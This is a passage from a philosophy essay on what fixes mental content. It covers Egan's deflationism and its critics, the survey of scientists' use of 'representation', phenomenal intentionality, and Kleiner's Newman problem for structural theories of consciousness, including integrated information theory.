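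Orlandi (2026), in the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, also doubts that the indeterminacy of content shows that it depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but in each use it measures something definite. Orlandi adds that realists will want to know why a mathematical description fits the brain so well, and will answer that the brain really computes with states that have content. This argument is weaker, since equations also fit the orbits of planets, which represent nothing.

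Another objection concerns vehicles, which Egan regards as real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something they take to be the content, such as a feature of a stimulus. When they revise the content, they may also revise the vehicle, for instance from one cell to a population of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that content can't lie outside the theory if scientists need it to identify what the theory is about. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that neuroscientists have to look for a variable that correlates with the signals. She can agree without giving up her view, because researchers could discover that a cell fires in one corner of a box before deciding whether it represents the corner.

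### Minds without content

Hutto and Myin defend a more radical view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). *Enactivists* explain cognition by an organism's interaction with its surroundings, and give less weight to inner representations of them. Hutto and Myin argue that content can't be built from anything the natural sciences describe. They accept that some states covary with things in the world, and that some devices have the biological function of responding to this covariation. But a state with content is accurate or inaccurate, and covariation is neither. Adding a function doesn't seem to help, because a heart that fails to pump has gone wrong without being mistaken about anything. Adding a match of structure doesn't seem to help either, because a key matches its lock but is not true or false of it.

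Hutto and Myin call this the *hard problem of content*. They conclude that basic minds, which include animal minds and much of human perception and action, have no content. They accept that people have thoughts that are true or false, but think such thoughts depend on language and shared practices.

As Egan reports, they see three options: give up content, hope for some other natural explanation of it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. She proposes a fourth, which is to keep content only in the gloss. Hutto and Myin reply in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that if the arguments for a view like hers are good, they are reasons to think that some cognition has no content. This seems fair, because if the theory proper explains everything a frog does without mentioning content, the two sides differ about frogs mainly in whether to keep using the word "content".

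Rupert defends content against Hutto and Myin, and against Ramsey, who argued that detectors are mere links in a causal chain. One of their objections is that covariation occurs throughout nature, including where nobody would speak of representation. Rupert answers that electrostatic forces also occur throughout nature, yet they help explain how cells copy DNA into RNA. If common ingredients could never combine into something distinctive, only fundamental physics would have its own subject matter.

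Rupert illustrates what content explains with a person who has an inner unit that covaries with the presence of an acquaintance, John. The unit helps her greet John and lend him something he asked for. One day she says "Hi, John" to Tom, a stranger. If the unit represents John, we can group this greeting with the earlier ones and explain it as a mistake. We could instead say the unit represents "John or Tom", which fits everything she has done so far. But Rupert thinks this would predict her later behaviour badly, just as a curve that passes through every point on a graph often misses the next one.

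The comparison with DNA shows that covariation could be an ingredient of content, but not that it is. Hutto and Myin could agree that the unit tracks John and still deny that it is false of Tom. The better argument is that some mistakes have a definite size and direction. The man who thought it was fifteen minutes earlier than it was missed his train by nearly fifteen minutes. After light activated their start-zone cells, Robinson and colleagues' mice sometimes ran past the reward zone, as if they were further back than they were. A failing heart does not err in a direction of this sort. If we say only that the mice's brains malfunctioned, we have no reason to expect the mice to overshoot.

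Egan could explain the overshoot by where the cells normally fire and how the brain uses them to keep track of distance. Shea would repeat that this leaves out why some outcomes count as successes, which he explains by how those outcomes became established. Egan answers that we can state these facts too without mentioning representation, and can explain success and failure by citing them directly.

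### Many representations or few

An argument of this form has also been popular with philosophers who believe in content but think only fairly sophisticated creatures have it. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that if an animal's sensitivity to something, and the biological function of that sensitivity, already explain what the animal does, calling its state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing. Michael Rescorla made the same point about bacteria that use the earth's magnetic field to find oxygen-free water, because biochemistry explains how they move.

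Artiga (2016) rejects such arguments in *Liberal Representationalism* and holds that many simple states represent. In the mating season, for example, male sticklebacks develop red bellies and attack anything else that has a red belly. The brain state that starts the attack has a producer and a consumer with the functions that a theory like Millikan's requires, and so does activity in the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Artiga follows Burge in calling his strategy "deflationism", but it is almost the opposite of Egan's.

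He seems right, since a simpler explanation need not exclude a representational one, as Shea argued with his example of dark moths. Burge's argument also supports a stronger conclusion than he wants, because Egan uses nearly the same argument to conclude that content is only a gloss even in theories of human vision.

The liberal view is fairly harmless if we don't read too much into the word "representation". It does not imply that sticklebacks have beliefs, and it leaves open what is special about human thoughts. But if even cells in the eye represent, learning that a state represents something tells us little about the creature that has it.

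### What scientists mean by the word

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey testing whether scientists know which states represent, as they might be expected to. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, mostly to researchers in the United States, and advertised on blogs and social media. In all, 736 people completed the survey. The reported statistics imply that, after exclusions, the main analyses used answers from about 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

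Each participant read four short accounts of an experiment in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures, such as faces. They rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions implied that the response was directed at something: that it represented, was about or identified the stimulus. Two were causal: that it responded to or processed the stimulus. The last was that the response carried information about the stimulus. In three of the four accounts, the researchers varied one detail at random.

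| What the account described | Answers of neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| A single cell, or a whole brain area | No detectable difference |
| An area that responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more with "represents" if it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| An area that merely correlated with faces, or one that also belonged to a network for recognising them | No detectable difference for "represents" |
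| An area for faces that responded once to a house | On average, they would not say that it misrepresented |

Most participants accepted that the response carried information about the stimulus, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet an overwhelming majority answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists are unsure what makes something a representation, and that they should make the concept more precise or stop using it.

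Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, objects that scientists use concepts for more than sorting things into kinds. Engineers, for example, model traffic as a fluid because the mathematics of fluids is useful, and they would give odd answers if asked whether traffic is a fluid. To find out what the concept of representation does for neuroscience, we would have to study what researchers can predict or discover by using it.

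The middle answer may also have been correct. On Shea's theory, whether a brain area represents faces depends on what the rest of the brain does with its activity and on how this has helped the person. The accounts said little about either, so someone who accepted his theory should have been unsure. The survey is good evidence that scientists share no precise definition, but not that nothing has content, just as disagreement about whether viruses are alive does not show that there are no viruses.

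We also can't settle what a state represents by looking up what scientists write. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* gives the example of a cell in the moth's ear, which different studies describe as representing bats' calls, the risk from bats, or ultrasound. Egan's view predicts this variety, since the studies had different aims. But so does the simpler hypothesis that biologists studying moths seldom need to be that careful about their wording.

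### The theorist's own thoughts

On Egan's view, scientists' purposes select one content for the frog. But a purpose has content too. A scientist who wants to explain how frogs catch prey has a thought about frogs, and we can ask what makes it about frogs. If the answer is another person's purpose in describing her, the same question arises about that person. If the answer is her own purpose, the explanation is circular.

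Egan distinguishes her view from the interpretivism of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett on the ground that inner states have their causal roles whatever anyone thinks of them. So despite this regress, the scientist can run experiments and write papers without an interpreter. But the regress does threaten the claim that a gloss makes content determinate. W. V. Quine pointed out that whenever there is a fly, there are also undetached parts of a fly and a brief stage in its life. Egan says that theorists write in public language, which favours flies over these alternatives. That helps only if the word "fly" already means fly. If words get their meaning from thoughts, some thoughts must have determinate content before anyone can write a gloss.

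Egan could restrict her account to the states that cognitive science posits inside the brain. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she left open how their contents relate to those of a whole person's thoughts. The regress would then stop at the person, but the person's thoughts are what we most wanted to explain. According to Orlandi, Egan's 2025 book extends the account to ordinary beliefs. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in that person, much as we use the number 20 to pick out a temperature. The causes exist without the sentence, just as a room has its temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but measurement works only because people already understand the numbers.

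A commenter on Egan's summary of her book raised the related objection that scientists start from abilities they have already described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is. Egan accepts this, but denies that the explanation must therefore appeal to content. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that cognitive science is circular, but it does not explain what gives the scientists' descriptions their meaning.

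Chirimuuta argues in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* that scientific explanations are restricted to causes from the outset, so the fact that they leave out content is no reason to doubt it in everyday reasoning. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that she doesn't have to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures, and that her account gives proper weight to both. But if everyday thoughts keep their contents in full, some contents do not depend on a gloss, and we still need to know what determines them.

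Hutto and Myin avoid the regress because, on their view, people acquire contents together through shared practices, and no observer has to assign them. Their difficulty is explaining how creatures without content could have established such practices. Their explanation would have to start from covariation, biological function and the ways animals affect one another, and they have already argued that the first two are not enough.

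## The view that conscious experience fixes content

On Egan's view, a scientist's purposes decide whether a frog's brain state represents food, so the scientist's own thoughts must already be about something. Some philosophers think this regress stops at conscious experience. When a woman sees a red cube, there is something it is like for her to see it. These philosophers hold that anyone who had exactly that experience would, just by having it, represent something red and cube-shaped. Nobody would have to interpret the experience or find a use for it. This kind of representation is called *phenomenal intentionality*, where "phenomenal" refers to the felt side of mental life.

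The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the view. On the weakest version, experience gives some mental states their content. Most defenders, including Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Adam Pautz, hold that all other content derives at least partly from these states, much as words get their meaning from what speakers intend. A few defenders, including Angela Mendelovici, think that no other states are really about anything.

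### What experience seems to supply

Horgan and Tienson (2002) start with an ordinary case of seeing, in which someone looks at a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. She sees the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as nearer than the chair. It is hard to imagine her experience staying the same if she did not see things this way. Horgan and Tienson argue that two creatures with the same experiences throughout their lives would therefore share many perceptual beliefs and, because of these, many other beliefs too.

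Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that experience also makes error possible. When it looks to someone as if something X-shaped is in front of her, she is right if there is such a thing and wrong if there is not. The way things look would then be enough to set a standard that the world might not meet, and neither correlation nor shared structure sets such a standard.

A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. A brain in a vat is physically identical to a normal woman's brain, and a computer gives it the same stimulation hers receives. When she believes she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, the brain seems to believe the same of itself, and to be mistaken. Yet the computer, not beaches or drinks, causes its beliefs. Robert Wilson replies that such intuitions already depend on a theory, and that opponents of the view will not share them. The case is no more decisive than Swampman,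 about whom philosophers also disagree.

Even if experience and content always go together, experience might not fix content. Brie Gertler objected to Siewert that having a certain content might instead produce the feeling. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that Horgan and Tienson have not shown that experience and content vary together in the way their conclusion requires, especially outside perception. David Papineau denies that experiences can be true or false just because of how they feel. On his view, as Mendelovici (2023) describes it in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, experiences correlate with things in the world but are not in themselves relations to them.

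### The argument from indeterminacy

The argument that bears most directly on rival interpretations is that information, structure and function leave open several possible contents for a mental state, yet our thoughts are about one thing and not its rivals. On this view, something else must therefore determine which content a thought has, and experience is the best candidate.

Quine's point about flies also applies to rabbits. Defenders of the argument say that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the earth could not tell whether someone was thinking about a rabbit or about undetached rabbit parts. Saul Kripke gave a similar example from arithmetic. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a girl has only added numbers below 57, all her answers fit both operations. She may be disposed to say that 68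 plus 57 is 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so her dispositions do not settle which operation she means.

The second step is fairly secure for people, even if it fails for frogs. To state the problem, we have to distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts, and it is hard to see how we could do this if we could not think about one rather than the other. This counts against the objection that human thoughts are no more determinate than a frog's.

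Anyone who accepts this argument must also accept *dualism* about consciousness, the view that it is something over and above the physical world. According to the first step, all the physical facts together leave content open. If experience settles content, then the physical facts cannot settle what experiences we have, because otherwise they would settle content too. Phenomenal intentionality itself does not require dualism. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz adopts the motto that experience fixes determinate content, but he objects to the argument for related reasons.

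A physicalist can weaken the first step and say only that the physical facts cited by existing theories leave content open. A further physical fact, perhaps whatever makes a brain conscious, could then settle it, but so might a better theory of information or use. Woodward thinks that no such improvement would be enough, because indeterminacy is only a symptom of a deeper problem, that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. Someone who thinks they can will not accept this premise. Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, thinks that two other arguments against informational theories, by Jonathan Lowe and Kriegel, beg the question in the same way.

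### Does thinking feel like anything?

Experience can make a thought about rabbits rather than their parts only if the two thoughts feel different. Horgan and Tienson argue that there are such differences, using the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which might be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They think the two readings feel different even though the words are the same. Galen Strawson compares a French speaker and an English speaker listening to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding.

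Critics answer that the feelings come from accompanying images. One reading might call up a long drive and the other a crowded spare room. Mendelovici tried to control for this by comparing thoughts about a chiliagon, which has a thousand sides, with thoughts about a megagon, which has a million. Both shapes look like circles. Someone who wrongly calls a chiliagon a megagon may have the same images and words in mind as someone thinking about a megagon. Any difference in how their thoughts feel would then have to come from what they are thinking. But it isn't obvious that their thoughts do feel different, and Mendelovici herself holds that the experience of thinking is too thin to supply all the contents we normally ascribe to thoughts.

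Wilson tried the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president while having images from a television speech, then wandered about and had the same thought with nothing distinctively Bush-like in his experience. If he was right, thoughts with the same content need not share a feeling. A defender of the view can allow that several feelings produce the same content, but must still explain what those feelings have in common that produces it.

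These examples are also too easy, because any reasonable theory can distinguish going to see relatives from having them to stay. In the case of arithmetic, what the girl feels when she works out 2 plus 3 would have to determine what counts as the right answer for numbers she has never considered. It is hard to see how any feeling, however distinctive, could do that.

The view has better prospects in perception. Someone can see a square grid of dots as rows or as columns. Exchanging the rows and columns leaves the grid's structure unchanged, so its structure does not determine which she sees, but her experience does. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, argues that attention and the principles by which we group things help to fix perceptual content by changing what an experience is like. He is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality, but says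 earlier claims that it resolves indeterminacy were largely programmatic.

### Contents that nobody feels

Most readers believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, though they were not thinking about it. John Searle suggested that such a belief is a disposition to have the corresponding conscious thought. But a man who sincerely thinks that women are as able as men may still treat them as less able, and we would naturally say he has an unconscious sexist belief. Strawson and Mendelovici deny that beliefs we are not thinking about have content. On Pautz's account, a person's sensory experiences and the causal roles of those experiences determine what it is rational for her to believe, and this determines what she does believe.

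Unconscious processing in the brain is harder to account for, since it may never lead to a conscious thought with the same content. Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact, including those about experience, except facts about derived content. Its own thoughts get their content from experience, so there is no regress. But the interpreter needs a reason to choose one content over another. If information, structure and function don't settle whether the vole's cell represents an owl or a pattern on the retina, perfect rationality won't settle it either. If they do settle it, we may not need the interpreter.

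Others deny that unconscious states are about anything, though they accept that it can be useful to treat them as if they were. For the frog and the vole, this view is close to Egan's, unless the animals have experiences that fix what their states represent.

Experience also fails to distinguish between things that seem exactly alike. Suppose Alice has a brother called Bob, and on a distant copy of the earth Twin Alice, who has always had the same experiences as Alice, also has a brother called Bob. Each thinks "Bob is happy". Alice's thought is true if her own brother is happy, whether or not the other Bob is. For the same reason, the feel of counting the windows cannot explain why the woman is thinking about her own flat and not the identical one upstairs.

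Siewert and Kriegel say that the two Alices' thoughts have the same content, which applies to different people in different settings, as the word "here" applies to different places. Others, including Brian Loar, give the thoughts two layers. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar uses experience to explain how a person's thoughts represent things to her. Her relations to her surroundings then help to determine which things she is thinking about. The division is reasonable, but it brings back the causal links that Stampe relied on to say which twin was in the photograph.

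The view also needs an account of experience. Its defenders find it inconceivable that someone could have an experience of red without representing red, but that does not explain how the experience comes to represent anything. Lerchner's appeal to a mapmaker, on whom he thinks all computation depends, leaves this unexplained too. Some philosophers think that experience consists in tracking things in the environment. If so, content depends on experience, but experience depends on tracking relations, and the view appealed to experience because those relations left content indeterminate.

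### A space of colours

One way to account for experience is to describe its structure. In a *quality space*, each point stands for a quality that someone can experience, and similar qualities are close together. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* gives the example of colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. Researchers can then look for brain activity with a matching arrangement.

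Some go further and hold that an experience is nothing more than its place in such a structure. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* sets out the view that the experience of a shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other colour experience. Like Russell's claim about the physical world, this view leaves only a pattern of relations.

Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that many claims about the structure of conscious experience have almost no content as researchers usually understand them. For example, the claim that a creature's colour experiences have a certain structure normally counts as true if the creature experiences the qualities in the structure and the relation among them exists. But in mathematics a relation is only a set of pairs or longer groups. By Newman's theorem, a suitable set always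 exists if there are enough qualities, so the claim amounts only to a claim about how many qualities there are.

Suppose a scientist claims that a creature has four colour experiences, red, orange, blue and turquoise, which form two pairs. We would expect red to go with orange and blue with turquoise. But pairing red with blue and orange with turquoise gives the same structure, and so does pairing red with turquoise and orange with blue. Any four experiences can be paired in these ways, even if the creature notices no similarity among them.

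With people, we can avoid the difficulty by pointing to an orange patch and a red one and explaining that we mean the likeness they see between them. Kleiner thinks that we cannot do this with animals or machines that do not share our language, so a theory about their experiences can describe only the abstract structure.

### Integrated information theory

He regards *integrated information theory* as the clearest case. The theory calculates a complicated structure from a mathematical description of a physical system in a particular state, and this structure is meant to specify what the system experiences. But according to Kleiner, the theory does not specify which features of experience the parts of the structure correspond to. Chalmers has called this its Rosetta Stone problem. If the claim about experience is only that some relation among the system's qualities has the calculated structure,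 it is true of any system with the right number of qualities. The step from the calculated structure to an experience is then empty, although the calculation itself is not, since it depends on how the system works.

Supporters of the theory have begun to fill this gap for one kind of experience. *Of maps and grids* seeks to explain in causal terms why we experience a visual field as extended, with regions and locations. Someone who says which parts of the calculated structure correspond to which regions claims more than that a relation exists. The objection then applies only where the theory lacks such an interpretation, as it may for a creature whose senses are unlike ours.

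Most theories of consciousness escape the objection because they try to explain only whether something is conscious, not what the experience is like. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, cites a list of at least 39 theories, most of them of this kind. He knows of only two that define a space of experiences, one of which is integrated information theory.

### A stricter condition

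Kleiner responds by changing what it takes for a structure to be a structure of experience. Besides the relation existing as a list, the creature must experience something that corresponds to it, such as a likeness between two colours. He also requires that any change in the experience that preserves this feature preserves the relation, and vice versa. It would be too weak to require only that some such feature exists, or that it holds between two things, because a list pairing red with blue could then qualify through the likeness between red and orange.

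The table compares two of the lists for the creature's four colours.

| Pair of colours | Do they look alike? | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | Yes | Included | – |
| Blue and turquoise | Yes | Included | – |
| Red and blue | No | – | Included |
| Orange and turquoise | No | – | Included |
| Red and turquoise | No | – | – |
| Orange and blue | No | – | – |

Suppose the creature sees red and orange together, and then blue and turquoise. Both pairs are on list 1, and the likeness remains. If it sees red and blue instead, that pair is not on the list, and the likeness disappears. The likeness is therefore present exactly when the pair is on list 1.

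List 2 is a structure of the creature's experience only if the creature experiences a relation that holds between red and blue, and between orange and turquoise, but not between red and turquoise. That relation can't be looking alike, because neither pair on the list looks alike. It can't be looking different either, because red and turquoise also look different. If all four colours looked equally unlike one another, the scientist's claim might be false, although the creature would still have four experiences.

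This does answer the charge of triviality, but Kleiner admits a limit. He introduces the condition through automorphisms, and many structures have none except the one that leaves everything in place. He replies that such structures cannot satisfy his condition and so do not count. That would be a serious problem, because a series of five greys from dark to light is such a structure, and "lighter than" is one of the clearest cases of experienced structure. But his formal definition, which applies to the related items in each change, does not seem to exclude the series. If someone sees black and dark grey, and then light grey and white, the second of each pair is lighter on the list and also looks lighter.

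The condition also leaves open which quality is which. Of the 24 ways to match the scientist's four items with the creature's four colours, 8 preserve the pairs, the same number as for the ring of chambers in the vole's burrow. A structure with no symmetries could avoid this problem. Colour experience may be asymmetrical enough, but then the claim that each shade is just its place in colour space depends on that space being asymmetrical.

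### What the senses carry over

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, holds that an experience is its place in a structure, and he accepts that this works fully only if the structure has no symmetries. He also faces a Newman problem about the brain. Light, pressure and chemicals all reach the brain as nerve impulses, so it seems to receive only a pattern of differences, with no information about what differs.

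His answer is a version of Russell's. When something touches an arm in one place and then another, the two touches activate different nerve fibres, one after the other. The nervous system does not receive the pressure itself, but relations of space and time can pass through the senses because neurons are in space and time too. Other qualities connect with these relations because the senses overlap. A black surface in the sun looks dark and feels hot, and someone can both hear a deep bass note and feel it in the stomach.

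This works best for time, because "earlier than" can hold between the impulses as well as between the touches. With space, the brain has to use the difference between fibres, and a fibre's position matters only if later processing responds to it. The likeness of red to orange is not a relation of space or time, so feeling that a red surface is warm does not tell us what that likeness is. Kleiner adds that Lyre explains what a subject can represent, whereas Kleiner himself asks what a theorist's claim about structure means.

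In *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, Chalmers concludes that everyone needs some non-logical notion in the base of their theory, since Newman's theorem applies to any purely logical description of the world, including Carnap's. He favours appealing to natural relations, which he regards as structural in a broad sense even if not logical.

Kleiner objects that people do not experience colours as a mathematical space. They see colours, some more alike than others, and the space is a way of describing this. So we would still have to say when a mathematical relation corresponds to a natural one, and he thinks that would require a condition like his. He also believes his proposal casts doubt on Chalmers's conclusion. But the proposal requires an experienced feature that remains or disappears as experience changes, and neither experience nor change is a logical notion. So the proposal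 seems to be an example of what Chalmers says everyone needs.

Someone who hopes experience will settle whether a thought is about rabbits or their parts can't identify an experience with its place in an abstract structure, because rival interpretations would still fit that structure. She has to appeal to the qualities of experience themselves and the similarities among them. A naturalist must then explain which physical facts give a brain those qualities, and why having them would make its thoughts be about rabbits.
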